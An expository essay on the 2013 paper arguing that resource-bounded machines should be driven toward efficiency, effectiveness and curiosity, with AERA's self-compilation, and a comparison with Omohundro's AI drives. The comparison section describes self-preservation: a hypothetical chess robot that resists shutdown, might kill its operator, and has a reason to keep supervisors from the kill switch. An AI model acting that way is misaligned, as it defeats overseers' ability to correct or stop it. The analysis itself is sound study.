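# Steunebrink et al. (2013) on why resource-bounded machines should be effective, efficient and curious

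## Ideas about machine drives and limited resources before 2013

*Resource-Bounded Machines are Motivated to be Effective, Efficient, and Curious* (2013) is a short conference paper by Bas Steunebrink, Jan Koutník and Jürgen Schmidhuber of the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA and Kristinn Thórisson and Eric Nivel of Reykjavik University. It appeared in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013), the proceedings of a conference held in Beijing that summer on building machines with broad rather than specialised intelligence. The paper starts from the premise that any machine in the real world has limited energy and time and only a partial view of its surroundings. Steunebrink and colleagues argue that such a machine "must be intrinsically motivated to become progressively better at utilizing resources", and that this one drive leads to efficiency (using less energy for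 the same task), effectiveness (using less time) and curiosity. The "must" is mostly an instruction to designers, although the title reads like a finding about such machines. They also suggest how AERA, an AI system they had already built, could follow this instruction.

The paper draws on Pei Wang's earlier work on limited resources and Schmidhuber's own earlier work on curiosity. It does not cite Steve Omohundro's account of AI drives, although Omohundro had already reached a partly similar set of drives by different reasoning.

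### Limited resources as part of intelligence

Since 1995 Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, has defined intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its surroundings while working with "insufficient knowledge and resources". *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* breaks this down into three conditions. The system must be finite, with roughly constant speed and memory that it has to manage. It must work in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes late. It must also be open to tasks with any content, including facts that contradict what it believes and jobs beyond its present skills.

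Ordinary programs are finite too, but they rarely meet the other two conditions. In *A General Theory of Intelligence* Wang gives the example of an algorithm that takes three seconds. A user who can wait only two seconds gets no answer, and waiting another four seconds after it finishes adds nothing. Wang finds "bounded" too weak a word because a program with bounded resources can still have enough for every task it accepts, if it refuses the hard ones. Under his stricter condition, no system can count on a correct or optimal answer. It can only use past experience to guess at the future and spread its effort accordingly. Steunebrink and colleagues adopted Wang's definition but kept "bounded" in their title.

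Steunebrink and colleagues contrast the definition with two well-known theories that ignore the resources a method uses. One concerns Q-learning, a method by which a program learns from rewards. The program keeps a table that estimates the reward that will follow each action in each situation. After every step, it moves the estimate for the action it took a little towards the reward it received plus the best estimate for the new situation. Watkins outlined a proof in 1989 that these estimates converge on the correct values with probability 1, and gave it more fully with Dayan in 1992; *An Elementary Proof that Q-learning Converges Almost Surely* (2021) traces the history. The proof requires the program to keep trying every action in every situation, and puts no limit on how long convergence takes. Steunebrink and colleagues point out that a method without this guarantee may have a better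 answer when time runs out. They add that when programmers replace the table with nonlinear functions in some methods of this family, the guarantee is lost or becomes an open question, but these versions work better on many practical tasks.

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect agent, is even further from practice. It considers every environment that a computer program could generate and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer therefore starts with about a thousandth of the weight. AIXI uses these weights and its history to calculate the expected reward of every course of action, then takes the first step of the best one. No program can compute K in general, so no machine can run AIXI. A computable variant, AIXItl, has an exponential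 slowdown that, according to Steunebrink and colleagues, rules out timely decisions in interesting real-world settings.

Legg and Hutter (2007) had already answered this complaint in *Universal Intelligence*. They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and AIXI gets the highest possible score on their formal version of this definition. They write that adding resource limits to the definition is "either superfluous, or wrong". If limits are an unavoidable part of reality, every agent has them and the definition need not mention them. If they are not, someone might discover a vastly more powerful kind of computer, and it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. Legg and Hutter also argue that a rat that solved problems as well as a human would not be more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller.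 Wang replies that a theory can idealise so far that it loses a defining feature of its subject, and that a limited system need not come to resemble AIXI as its resources grow. In *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Crosby and Shevlin later suggested amending Wang's definition to give success at tasks a slightly larger role.

This disagreement is partly about the word "intelligence", and the 2013 argument doesn't require all of Wang's position. Legg and Hutter themselves say that a key goal of AI is to find the algorithms that achieve the most intelligence per unit of computation. One can accept AIXI as the definition of perfect intelligence and still want a robot to monitor its battery level. In *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents*, Schut and Wooldridge had argued, without redefining intelligence, that an autonomous agent can carry out only a limited amount of computation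 and so needs a mechanism for making the best use of it. They too meant a mechanism that someone has to supply.

### Schmidhuber's curiosity reward

Schmidhuber had been working on curious machines since 1990. The version that matters most for the 2013 paper is in *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008), where he ties curiosity to data compression. A model that predicts observations well can also store them in fewer bits, because it has to record only its mistakes. Learning therefore shows up as a shorter description of the past, and Schmidhuber proposes to reward the agent for the shortening:

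r(t) ∝ C(t−1) − C(t)

Here C(t−1) is the number of bits the agent's model needed to encode its history before the latest round of learning, and C(t) is the number it needs to encode the same history afterwards.

Suppose a robot watches a flashing lamp, finds no pattern, and stores a record of 1,000 bits. It then learns that the lamp repeats a sequence, with some exceptions, and recodes the record in 400 bits. Its reward is the number of bits saved, 1,000 − 400 = 600. Further study leaves the record at 400 bits, so the reward is then 400 − 400 = 0. If the lamp had flickered at random, the robot could not have shortened the record and would have received no reward. A robot in a dark room would also receive none, because its record was short to begin with. Schmidhuber therefore rejects the usual measure of surprise in information theory, under which a screen of white noise is maximally surprising.

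Both figures must refer to the same history. Suppose the record had grown to 3,000 bits by the time the new model was ready, and the new model encoded all of it in 1,200. Comparing that with the old figure of 1,000 would penalize the robot by 200 for a real discovery. The old model would have needed 3,000 bits for the longer record, so the proper reward is 1,800.

Schmidhuber passes the reward to a second component, the controller, which learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. The controller comes to favour things that the model cannot yet compress but can learn to compress, and moves on as they become familiar. A designer can add the curiosity reward to an ordinary external one, such as a penalty for bumping into walls. Schmidhuber acknowledges that testing a model on the whole history may take many steps, so the reward can arrive long after the action that earned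 it.

He also offers a version of C that counts running time. It adds the model's length in bits to the logarithm of the time the model takes to reproduce the history. Halving the running time then counts as much as shortening the model by one bit, so a model that stays the same length but runs in 512 steps instead of 1,024 earns a reward of 1. The theory of curiosity therefore already included speed in 2008, but only the speed of the model itself.

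Schmidhuber grants that a universal learner like AIXI would find out by itself whether exploration is worthwhile. But he argues that such learners have enormous hidden constant slowdowns, and that a machine with a fixed number of operations per second, in a world where external rewards are rare, cannot spare the computation to discover the value of curiosity from scratch. Curiosity therefore "should be prewired". Limited resources are the designer's reason for installing the drive, and Schmidhuber does not argue that they would produce it on their own. He also assumes that a better explanation of the past can only help with future tasks, setting aside the possibility that curiosity may "kill the cat".

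### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro, the president of Self-Aware Systems, asked what any capable system would do to achieve a given goal. He set out his reasoning in a September 2007 talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), and in a paper from the same period, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007). His running example is a chess program.

Omohundro argues that a system that has a goal and can modify itself will end up as what economists call a rational agent. It will have a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will choose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their estimated probabilities. He argues that other ways of choosing waste resources. Somebody who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley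 will drive in a circle, wasting fuel. Somebody with inconsistent estimates of the odds will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. A self-improving machine would look for such faults in advance, whereas evolution removes them only where they have done damage. As an example of a fault that evolution has left, Omohundro recalls a bird that came back every day for a month to attack its reflection in a car bumper.

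In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) doubts that the pressure is so general. An agent that does not expect to meet clever bookmakers loses little by holding a few inconsistent beliefs, and it saves the effort of correcting them. Omohundro's derivation also treats calculating expected utility as if it took no resources, though Omohundro discussed the effects of limited computational power in a later paper.

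The next step concerns resources. Whatever a system computes or builds, it needs space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy in a form that can do useful work. For almost any goal, more of these is better, and Omohundro derives four drives from that:

- Efficiency: the system gets more done with the resources it already has. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk from March 2008, he adds that a better algorithm or a faster rate of learning pays off for the system's entire future.
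- Self-preservation: a chess program that someone has switched off wins no more games.
- Acquisition: the system seeks further matter, energy and space, and it has no reason of its own to care whom it hurts in getting them.
- Creativity: the system looks for new subgoals that raise its expected utility.

Omohundro uses "drives" in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) to mean "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". They can arise even if no programmer built them in or thought of them. A designer can give the system a top-level goal that conflicts with a drive, but the system then achieves its other goals less well. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He observes that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, though doing so helps with many other aims.

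Omohundro's efficiency drive includes a rule for dividing resources, which he calls the resource balance principle. In his example, a designer divides space in a body between the heart and the lungs. If a little more room would add more expected utility in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should move space to the heart until the two gains are equal. The same rule applies to a machine's memories, whose only purpose, in Omohundro's view, is to improve later decisions. The system should store in full a lesson about tigers that may one day save its life. It compresses a less important memory, merges a still less important one with others into a single compressed model, and may entirely forget an experience that will never recur. Schmidhuber's theory also involves compression, but his first instruction is to store the entire raw history, whereas Omohundro's system decides how much of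 each memory to keep by its expected use.

Bostrom gave the general idea its usual name, the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some intermediate aims would raise the chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and acquiring resources.

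All of these are instrumental goals, which an agent pursues only because they help with some other goal. Schmidhuber's curiosity is an intrinsic motivation, because the designer builds in a reward that does not depend on the external task. The two can produce the same behaviour for a long time, until that behaviour stops being useful. For example, a chess program with a compression reward, no competing task and access to a library about butterflies will keep reading for as long as it is learning, even if this never helps it win a game. If its only goal is to win at chess, it will read only as far as it expects butterflies to help, which is probably not far. Schmidhuber did defend curiosity as useful, but that is the designer's reason for installing the reward, and the agent receives the reward whether or not its curiosity is useful. Steunebrink and colleagues applied his word "intrinsically"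 to the economical use of resources, which Omohundro had derived as an instrumental goal.

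## The 2013 argument step by step

Steunebrink and colleagues make the case for this motivation in ordinary prose, without numbering its premises. In order, their steps are roughly these:

1. Any machine in the real world has limited energy, input and time.
2. A machine that spends less energy and time on a task often earns a higher reward for it. It also has more left for later tasks and for exploring.
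3. It cannot store everything it observes, and if it deletes everything it can only react to the present. It therefore has to compress its observations, which amounts to learning from them. What it learns can also help it save energy and time.
4. So even a machine whose use of resources is acceptable would do better to use less.
5. People have a lot of work for machines, and share resources with them.
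6. So designers should give each machine a drive to keep improving its use of resources.
7. This drive leads to efficiency, effectiveness and curiosity.
8. A machine that can convert its skills into a faster form should be motivated to do so.

Steunebrink and colleagues report no experiments and prove no theorems. They mention promising results, unpublished at the time, from a prototype of AERA, but say the details of testing are beyond the paper's scope. According to the AGI Conference's *Prizes* page, the paper won that year's $1,000 Kurzweil Prize for Best AGI Idea, and the best paper prize went to another team.

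### The three resources

Energy matters a great deal to a battery-powered mobile robot but little to a machine plugged into the wall. Steunebrink and colleagues treat material resources, including memory space, as forms of energy, but allow designers to count them separately where useful.

Input is everything the machine has observed since it was first switched on. It is a limited resource because no machine can observe the whole world at once. A robot with one camera has to choose where to point it and which new observations to bring about, for example by opening a cupboard.

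Time is measured by a clock outside the machine, not by counting processor cycles. Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm's speed by how its running time grows with the size of the problem, and ignore constant factors. They would therefore put two algorithms in the same class even if one were a thousand times slower at every size. A robot using the slower one may miss its deadline.

The three resources are related. A machine can often finish sooner by using more energy, or save energy by going slower. One exception Steunebrink and colleagues give is a robot swimming through cornstarch mixed with water, which stiffens when something pushes through it quickly. A machine also can't meet some deadlines, however much energy it uses.

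They summarise their terms in a table, which in substance is this:

| Resource | Result of compressing it | Name of the drive | How to obtain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Efficiency | (none) | Work |
| Input | Learning | Curiosity | Play |
| Time | Effectiveness | (none) | Dream |

Two cells are empty because English has no single word for the drive to save energy or the drive to save time. Work, Play and Dream are three kinds of activity for the machine. Playing brings in new observations, and a machine could gain time by using an idle night to speed up its skills, but Steunebrink and colleagues do not explain how work obtains energy. Perhaps they mean that people will keep a useful machine charged.

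"Compression" means slightly different things in different rows. A machine compresses energy or time by using less of it. It compresses input by describing what it has already observed in fewer bits, and it may well look for more to observe. A curious robot that explores for an hour can end up with far more input and a better compression of it.

### From saving resources to a built-in drive

"Effective" usually means achieving the intended result, but in the table it refers only to speed. Taken literally, the terms also describe a change, because a machine counts as efficient only if it is compressing its energy use. So a robot that cuts its consumption from 100 joules per task to 90 would count as efficient, but one that has always used 20 would not.

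The reasons for saving energy and time in step 2 are familiar, and Steunebrink and colleagues add that doing so helps a machine survive. An obvious objection to their case for compressing input is that storage keeps getting cheaper. They answer that sensors will probably improve too, and may produce data faster than anyone can store it. Even with enough storage, they consider a complete record unnecessary, because regularities in the real world allow a shorter description.

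Steunebrink and colleagues then define success and failure by thresholds. A designer sets a limit for each resource, such as a deadline or an energy budget, and the machine fails at its goal as soon as it exceeds any of them. Suppose a delivery robot has ten minutes and 50 kilojoules for a trip. If it arrives in six minutes but uses 55 kilojoules, it has failed. Nine minutes and 45 kilojoules is acceptable, and eight minutes and 40 kilojoules is better. But a trip that takes seven minutes and 48 kilojoules has no clear ranking against one that takes nine minutes and 40 kilojoules, because it is faster but uses more energy. They accept that designers may have to trade one resource against another in such cases.

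A machine designed only to stay within its thresholds could stop improving once it was safely inside them. To argue that it should keep improving, Steunebrink and colleagues need the claim that using fewer resources is always better, and a reason for the machine to act on it. They appeal to human needs: resources are limited, humans need them too, and "we have a lot of work to be done by machines". They conclude that becoming better "should be implemented as an intrinsic motivation for machines".

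The instruction to designers enters the argument here. Until this point, the text is about what would be good for a machine or its users. The table's caption also uses "should be driven", whereas the title uses "are motivated". The abstract's claim that the drive "naturally leads to" the three qualities concerns only what happens once a machine has the drive. Steunebrink and colleagues never describe a machine that acquired it merely by running short of resources.

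Their later wording is less careful. In December 2013 a larger team that included four of the five published a long technical report on AERA, *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*. In it, Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013) recall having argued that curiosity "results from" the need to overcome a scarcity of inputs, which is closer to the earlier paper's title. Yet they also define a drive as an "innate" top-level goal that the programmer supplies, such as "keep operating successfully". Since a machine can never directly observe that it has achieved such a goal, the programmer also writes a rule that connects the goal to something observable, such as a reward from the owner. Nivel and colleagues even forbid the system to rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations, because it might then escape the constraints its designers had imposed. According to the *Frequently Asked Questions*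 page on the project's OpenAERA website, too, programmers provide the system's drives in "a tiny amount of bootstrap code".

### Better knowledge and faster skills

A machine with the drive can use less energy and time in two ways. It can find a better sequence of actions, such as a smoother path for its arm when it reaches for a cup. Or it can carry out the same sequence faster or with less energy, for example by running the same program on a faster processor.

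A machine needs knowledge to find a better sequence, and it gets that knowledge through curiosity. Steunebrink and colleagues adopt Schmidhuber's reward for compression progress and describe curiosity as a way for a machine to fill gaps in its knowledge before it needs that knowledge. Nobody can tell the machine which tasks are coming, but if the world has regularities, some of those it discovers now will probably be useful later. If the world responded at random, exploring would be useless, and the machine could do no better than act at random. Steunebrink and colleagues also assume that the surroundings are not too hostile, or that a human supervisor can keep the machine out of danger.

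A machine can sometimes explore while it works on a task, but usually it has too little time, or the two activities require it to be in different places.

More knowledge doesn't always make a machine faster. Steunebrink and colleagues give the example of someone who has just learned to tie shoelaces and takes ten seconds to do it. The learner needs practice, not further explanation, to get down to three seconds. They suggest that practice moves the skill from a high-level system in the brain, probably the motor cortex, to a low-level one that runs it automatically.

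Later work on rats supports part of this. In *Distinct roles for motor cortical and thalamic inputs to striatum*, Wolff, Ko and Ölveczky (2022) trained rats to press a lever twice, about 700 milliseconds apart. When they silenced neurons that connect the motor cortex to the striatum, a region deeper in the brain, untrained rats could not learn the task, but rats that had already learned it performed as well as before. However, Wolff and colleagues suggest that the motor cortex may guide learning in the striatum without first storing the skill itself, in which case practice would not "move" the skill. The shoelaces are only an analogy in the 2013 argument, so the argument depends little on whether practice moves skills within the brain.

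The equivalent in a computer is the difference between interpreted and compiled code. An interpreter reads a high-level program and decodes each step as it runs, which is slow but keeps the program easy to inspect and change. A compiler translates the program into the processor's instructions beforehand. The compiled program does the same thing faster but is harder to inspect.

Steunebrink and colleagues distinguish this kind of compilation from training a neural network. Training improves the network's answers, but a trained network goes through the same steps as an untrained one, so it is no faster. They also distinguish it from a feature of the AI architecture Soar that stores successful solutions for quick retrieval but does not convert the reliable ones into a faster form. AERA was the only architecture they knew of that could choose parts of itself to compile.

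Compilation can help machines that spend longer choosing an action than performing it, though it cannot make a motor turn faster than its maximum speed. Steunebrink and colleagues count Shakey, an early mobile robot, and the Mars rovers among these machines.

Compiling a skill takes time, and afterwards the machine can no longer easily inspect or correct it. It should therefore compile only skills that are useful and reliable. Curiosity helps with this, and so improves efficiency even when the machine discovers nothing new. A curious machine tests the knowledge it is unsure of. If a test refutes something, the machine can delete it, and if the tests keep confirming it, the machine can compile it when there is time.

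### How AERA would compile itself

AERA stores most of its knowledge as small models of the form A → B, such as "if someone presses the handle, the door opens". It can use a model in both directions. If it observes someone pressing the handle, it predicts that the door will open. If its goal is an open door, it works backwards and sets the subgoal of pressing the handle. Another model may then connect that subgoal to a movement of the arm, and so on until AERA reaches a command it can send to a motor. Before it commits to a plan, it simulates the results to check for conflicts with its other goals.

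The system builds new models when a prediction fails or when it achieves a goal unexpectedly. In the version that Nivel and colleagues describe, it scores each one by its record:

reliability = correct predictions / (all predictions + 1)

A model right nine times out of nine scores 9/10, and one right 99 times out of 99 scores 99/100. The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a new model with a short, perfect record from ranking equal to an established one. For a chain of models, AERA multiplies the scores. A prediction from a chain of three models that each score 0.9 has a likelihood of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.73.

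These scores help AERA decide how to spend its computing time. It gives priority to work that is urgent, likely to succeed and relevant to its current goals, and delays or drops the rest. It narrows its attention to the most valuable goals when computing power is short, and considers less immediate ones when there is some to spare. A shortage therefore changes AERA's behaviour without further instruction, but only because programmers wrote the scheduler to respond this way.

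AERA normally interprets its models. *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013) specifies the language in which AERA represents them and a small virtual machine that executes the code at run time. Self-compilation is meant to avoid some of this interpretation. AERA looks for chains of models that it uses often and that have proved reliable, translates each chain into C++, compiles it and links the result into its own program. It moves the original models to disk and can retrieve them if the compiled version stops working correctly. Steunebrink and colleagues do not specify how AERA determines whether a chain is useful and reliable enough to compile.

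To show that a machine should pursue self-compilation, Steunebrink et al. compare time, working memory and disk storage. They assume that time is the most precious of these, followed by working memory and then storage. Self-compilation saves time and working memory but uses more storage. By their ranking this is an improvement, so a machine built on AERA "must be motivated" to adopt goals that eventually lead to self-compilation.

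The ranking alone does not quite support this conclusion. Saving a millisecond a year would hardly justify filling a disk, so the conclusion also depends on how much time a compiled chain saves, how often the machine will use it, and how long compilation takes. Steunebrink and colleagues give no such figures. In December, Nivel and colleagues still wrote only that they expected self-compilation to help AERA handle larger problems. They had implemented the self-modelling it relies on, but had not used that self-modelling in their demonstration system.

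Steunebrink and colleagues propose a way for AERA to find suitable goals. AERA already records how its confidence in each model changes. If its confidence in the door model is rising or falling quickly, the model is still unstable. AERA could then test the model by adopting its left-hand side, pressing the handle, as a goal and observing the result. If the door keeps opening, the model becomes a candidate for compilation. This would give AERA a form of curiosity, which it did not yet have.

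Searching thousands of models for good tests and checking that the tests won't interfere with the machine's assigned work also take time, so the machine needs a schedule.

### Work, Play and Dream

Steunebrink and colleagues propose a schedule based on the habits of the people around the machine, who sometimes have work for it, can sometimes watch over it, and are sometimes at lunch or asleep.

During Work, the machine uses what it already knows to pursue the goals a user gives it. It may record surprising events in a temporary buffer and learn from them if it has computing power to spare, but it does not explore.

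During Play, the machine explores out of curiosity. It starts playing when it has no assigned goals left or does not know how to achieve the ones it has. A person has to supervise, since a curious robot can damage itself. Steunebrink and colleagues imagine someone standing near the robot's kill switch. They want supervision even for a machine that operates only in a virtual world. Such a machine may be in no danger, but it can spend a lot of time on things unrelated to its purpose, and a supervisor can interrupt and suggest something more useful.

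The machine dreams when nobody can supervise it. The user disconnects it from its surroundings so that it cannot harm them or itself, and it can only compute. It works through the events in its buffer, adds what it learns to its models, and compresses or compiles its knowledge. If time remains, it invents tasks to try when it next plays.

AERA would choose its experiments while dreaming, carry them out while playing, and then, in a later dream, compile the models that passed. The machine has to schedule working, playing and dreaming. In principle they can run at the same time, but the machine will usually lack the computing power, and a robot cannot explore one room while working in another. Designers could copy the software to a second computer and let the copy play and dream, but Steunebrink and colleagues expect serious problems in keeping the two versions synchronised, and eventually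 ethical problems too.

Steunebrink et al. also hope that the scheme will make machines creative. The definition they use requires a creative product to be both new and useful. Play rewards the machine for novelty and Work rewards it for usefulness, so they call the framework "necessary and sufficient" for raising creative machines. The definition does not support this claim, because a machine could receive both rewards for different activities without ever producing anything both new and useful.

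Their explanation of why machines might need to dream is more convincing. Suppose that a machine records 100 surprising events an hour but has enough spare computing power to analyse only 60. The backlog grows by 40 an hour and fills a 320-event buffer in eight hours. Steunebrink and colleagues call such a machine "tired". If it can analyse 160 events an hour when it has nothing else to do, two hours of dreaming will clear the backlog. They suggest that any system with limited computing power and memory may need such periods.

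Here the limits create a need, whatever the designer intended, but they do not make the machine act on it. Without an instruction to stop and dream, a machine with a full buffer would lose new events or overwrite old ones.

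## The argument compared with Omohundro's, and whether its steps hold

Omohundro would expect a sufficiently capable machine to clear its buffer without any such instruction. If losing events made a chess robot play worse, that would be reason enough for it to stop and process them. A few months before the Beijing conference, Omohundro (2013), in *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good*, had set out a new version of his argument. The two arguments then compared as follows:

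| | Steunebrink and colleagues | Omohundro |
|---|---|---|
| Starting premises | Machines have limited energy, input and time, and people have a lot of work for them | Most goals require resources, and designers will build systems that come close to maximising expected utility |
| Resources | Energy (including memory), input, time | Space, time, matter, free energy |
| What follows | Efficiency, effectiveness, curiosity | Self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency, self-improvement |
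| Kind of drive | Intrinsic: the designer builds it in | Instrumental: it helps with some other goal |
| Purpose | Design advice | Prediction, with a warning to designers |
| Danger | A curious robot may damage itself or its surroundings, so a person supervises or disconnects it | A machine with a harmless-looking goal may hurt people and resist anyone who tries to stop it |

Steunebrink and colleagues cite fifteen works, none of them by Omohundro. They cite a paper on Soar from the 2008 conference where Omohundro presented his argument about drives, and Wang co-edited the volume containing Omohundro's paper.

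The arguments are closest on efficiency. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a post that draws on the preprint, Omohundro expects autonomous systems to avoid wasting any energy, matter, storage or time. This covers both efficiency and effectiveness as Steunebrink and colleagues use the terms. In 2007 Omohundro predicted that such systems would improve their own algorithms and compilers. For example, they might keep data compressed in main memory and expand it only in the cache, a technique he thought too complicated for human programmers. AERA's self-compilation is a modest example of this kind of self-improvement, although its programmers supplied the procedure.

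Curiosity only partly matches Omohundro's drives. Omohundro's 2007 creativity drive was a search for new ways to raise expected utility. In the 2013 post, Omohundro adds an exploration drive, a search for more resources that extends to outer space, where most of them are. A curious robot opens a cupboard because it may learn something, while Omohundro's robot opens it because there may be a battery inside or because it expects the information to be useful.

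Steunebrink and colleagues do not derive drives for self-preservation, goal protection or acquisition. They mention survival only in passing, and none of the ways they describe to obtain more resources involves taking them from anyone else.

Omohundro's chess robot is much less cooperative. It resists being unplugged, and if the roboticist keeps trying, it has a reason to kill the roboticist, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. It would also resist an owner who wanted it to play both chess and checkers, because it would then play less chess.

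Steunebrink and colleagues compare their machine to a small child whom parents should not leave alone, and they assume that the kill switch will work. But Omohundro's reasoning also applies to their machine. It has a built-in goal of using its resources better, which it cannot pursue while it is off, and it cannot play while its user has disconnected it. If it could plan far enough ahead, it would have a reason to keep its supervisor away from the switch, unless something counteracted this motive. Steunebrink and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

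### Omohundro on limited computation

Omohundro's prediction requires machines that can work out what helps them, which takes computation. *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (Omohundro, 2013) begins with Israel's Iron Dome missile-defence system as a case where designers have a strong reason to build such machines. Each interception requires two missiles at $50,000 each, so the control system has to weigh that cost against the harm the incoming rocket is likely to do. Firing at a rocket heading for an empty field would be a waste. Omohundro argues that designers will want such a system to come as close as possible to maximising expected utility.

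A full calculation is usually far too expensive. Suppose a machine can receive S different sensory inputs and take A different actions at each of N steps. Omohundro gives the number of computational steps for a straightforward calculation as

O(N · S^N · A^N)

where the O means that the formula leaves out constant factors. With ten possible inputs, ten actions and five steps, there are 10^5 sequences of inputs and 10^5 sequences of actions. That makes 10^10 combinations, each five steps long, or 5 × 10^10 computational steps. A computer that performs a billion of these per second would need 50 seconds. Looking six steps ahead would take it 100 minutes, and looking ten steps ahead would take more than 30,000 years.

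Omohundro therefore considers what he calls "rationally shaped" systems. A rational designer picks the program with the highest expected utility among all those that fit within the available time and memory. Omohundro formulates this choice mathematically in his 2011 slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI*. If the machine can do very little computing, the best program may only react to what it senses. As computing power grows, the best program begins to learn, then to remember particular episodes, to deliberate, to reason about its own reasoning and to improve itself, until there is enough power for it to be fully rational. In his slides for *Minds Making Minds* (2011), Omohundro lists curiosity and boredom among the features of systems that reason about their own reasoning. He also claims that every limited AI will want to improve itself, whereas a fully rational one has no need to.

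According to Omohundro, sufficiently powerful systems of this kind still have all the drives he derived for fully rational ones. Weaker systems may be unable to act on these drives at first, but he expects them to be driven to gain resources and improve themselves until they can. In the abstract of his earlier *Talk at Monash University, Australia* (2011), he claimed only that the drives also appear "in many regimes".

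The earlier claim is easier to defend. A program that only reacts to its current input cannot work out that more memory would help it, so it will seek more memory only if its designer built in that reaction. A designer who wants the machine to survive may also build in some self-protection. But on Omohundro's model, a designer who wants a working off switch would choose a program that leaves the switch alone, as long as the utility function included that wish and a suitable program was available.

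The model also provides a better argument for the 2013 paper's conclusion than the paper does. If a machine is too limited to calculate why it should save energy, a rational designer may build in the habit of saving it. The machine's limits then help explain why it has the drive to save energy, but the designer does the reasoning.

### When a limit affects what a machine tries to do

Three hypothetical delivery robots have the same small battery. The first chooses the route most likely to get the current parcel to its address. Its software doesn't represent the battery, so it drives until the battery is empty. The second aims to deliver as many parcels as possible and can predict that an empty battery will prevent later deliveries, so it saves energy. The third loses points for every kilojoule it uses, so it saves energy whether or not it can predict what will happen later.

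All three robots have the same limit, but it motivates only two of them. The second robot has an instrumental reason to save energy, as in Omohundro's argument, and the third has the kind of intrinsic motivation that Steunebrink and colleagues recommend. A limit affects what a machine tries to do only when the machine's goal, or its predictions about reaching that goal, take the limit into account.

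Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post on a Utrecht University website, makes a similar objection to Omohundro. A chess program searches through board positions, and its goal has no meaning outside that search, so more computing power would never lead it to consider stealing money or guarding its plug. This is right about a program that represents only the board, but it does not apply to Omohundro's chess robot, whose model of the world includes its battery, its owner and the plug.

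Steunebrink and colleagues have a good reply, because their argument does not rely on the limit alone. They list four principles that a machine must follow "by design": acknowledge that its resources are limited, identify which ones, try to use them better, and take them into account in all its reasoning and acting. A designer who followed these principles would not build the first robot.

If saving energy and time earns a machine more external reward, it already has a reason to save them, and a machine that could foresee the benefit would not need an extra drive to do so. The best reason to build one in anyway is the one Schmidhuber gave for curiosity, which is that a limited machine does not have enough computation to discover the drive's value from scratch. The second robot has to predict a whole day's deliveries to know what a kilojoule is worth, while the third only has to look up the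 penalty.

The penalty may be the wrong size, however. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points and uses 40 kilojoules. At 0.1 points per kilojoule the penalty is 4 points, so the trip is worth making. At 0.3 points per kilojoule it is 12, so a robot that maximises its total will stay in the depot. Steunebrink and colleagues would not call that an improvement, since they want machines to do their assigned work with fewer resources. But they give no rule for weighing the reward for saving resources against the reward for the work.

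### When an improvement is worth its price

Finding and making an improvement uses resources too. Suppose AERA takes 60 seconds to compile a chain of models, and the compiled chain saves half a second each time it runs. The chain has to run 60 / 0.5 = 120 times to save as much time as compiling it took, and the machine gains only from later runs. If another 60 seconds of work would save a further 0.05 seconds per run, the chain would have to run 1,200 times to make up for that extra work.

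Omohundro argues that a system should make improvements early, because it spends resources on each one only once and gains more the sooner it makes it. This is convincing for a machine that will run for a long time and do many similar tasks. If the owner will scrap the robot after 100 more uses of the skill, compiling it is a waste of time. And if the robot has a deadline in 30 seconds, it should finish the job first, however often it will need the skill afterwards.

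So the instruction to make machines perform "better and better" cannot apply without limit. Steunebrink and colleagues partly accept this, because they reserve compilation for useful and reliable skills.

The Work–Play–Dream schedule also reduces the amount of useful work that compiling displaces, because the processor may be mostly idle at night. If 60 seconds of compiling displaces only five seconds of other useful work, the machine makes up the lost time after ten uses instead of 120.

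Dreaming still uses electricity, and it takes time the machine may need to analyse a backlog of events. The machine also has to find out which chains are worth compiling. Suppose it spends ten minutes of otherwise useful time searching its models and finds five good candidates. That adds 120 seconds to the time spent on each chain, for a total of 180 seconds, and each chain must now be used 360 times to recover that time. Steunebrink and colleagues acknowledge that this search takes time, but they do not include it when they argue that AERA should be motivated to compile itself.

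### The dark-room problem

The third design principle is to "strive to minimize their usage / maximize their utilization", where "their" refers to the limited resources. Minimising usage and maximising utilisation are much the same for energy and time, but can be opposites for input. A robot designed to minimise its use of input could face a blank wall, which would save storage, energy and computing time.

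Neuroscientists and philosophers call a closely related difficulty the dark-room problem. It concerns Karl Friston's free-energy principle, the theory that living things survive by keeping their surprise low. Surprise here measures how improbable an observation is under the organism's model. An observation with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p bits. If animals minimise surprise, it seems that they should find a dark, quiet room and stay there.

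Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012), in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, debate this in the form of a conversation. Friston replies that surprise depends on what the organism expects. If a creature expects darkness only 1% of the time, the surprise of darkness is −log₂ 0.01, or about 6.6 bits, and the creature has a reason to leave. A cave animal that expects darkness with near certainty has almost no surprise and can stay. Friston argues that evolution and development have given each creature expectations that suit its way of life.

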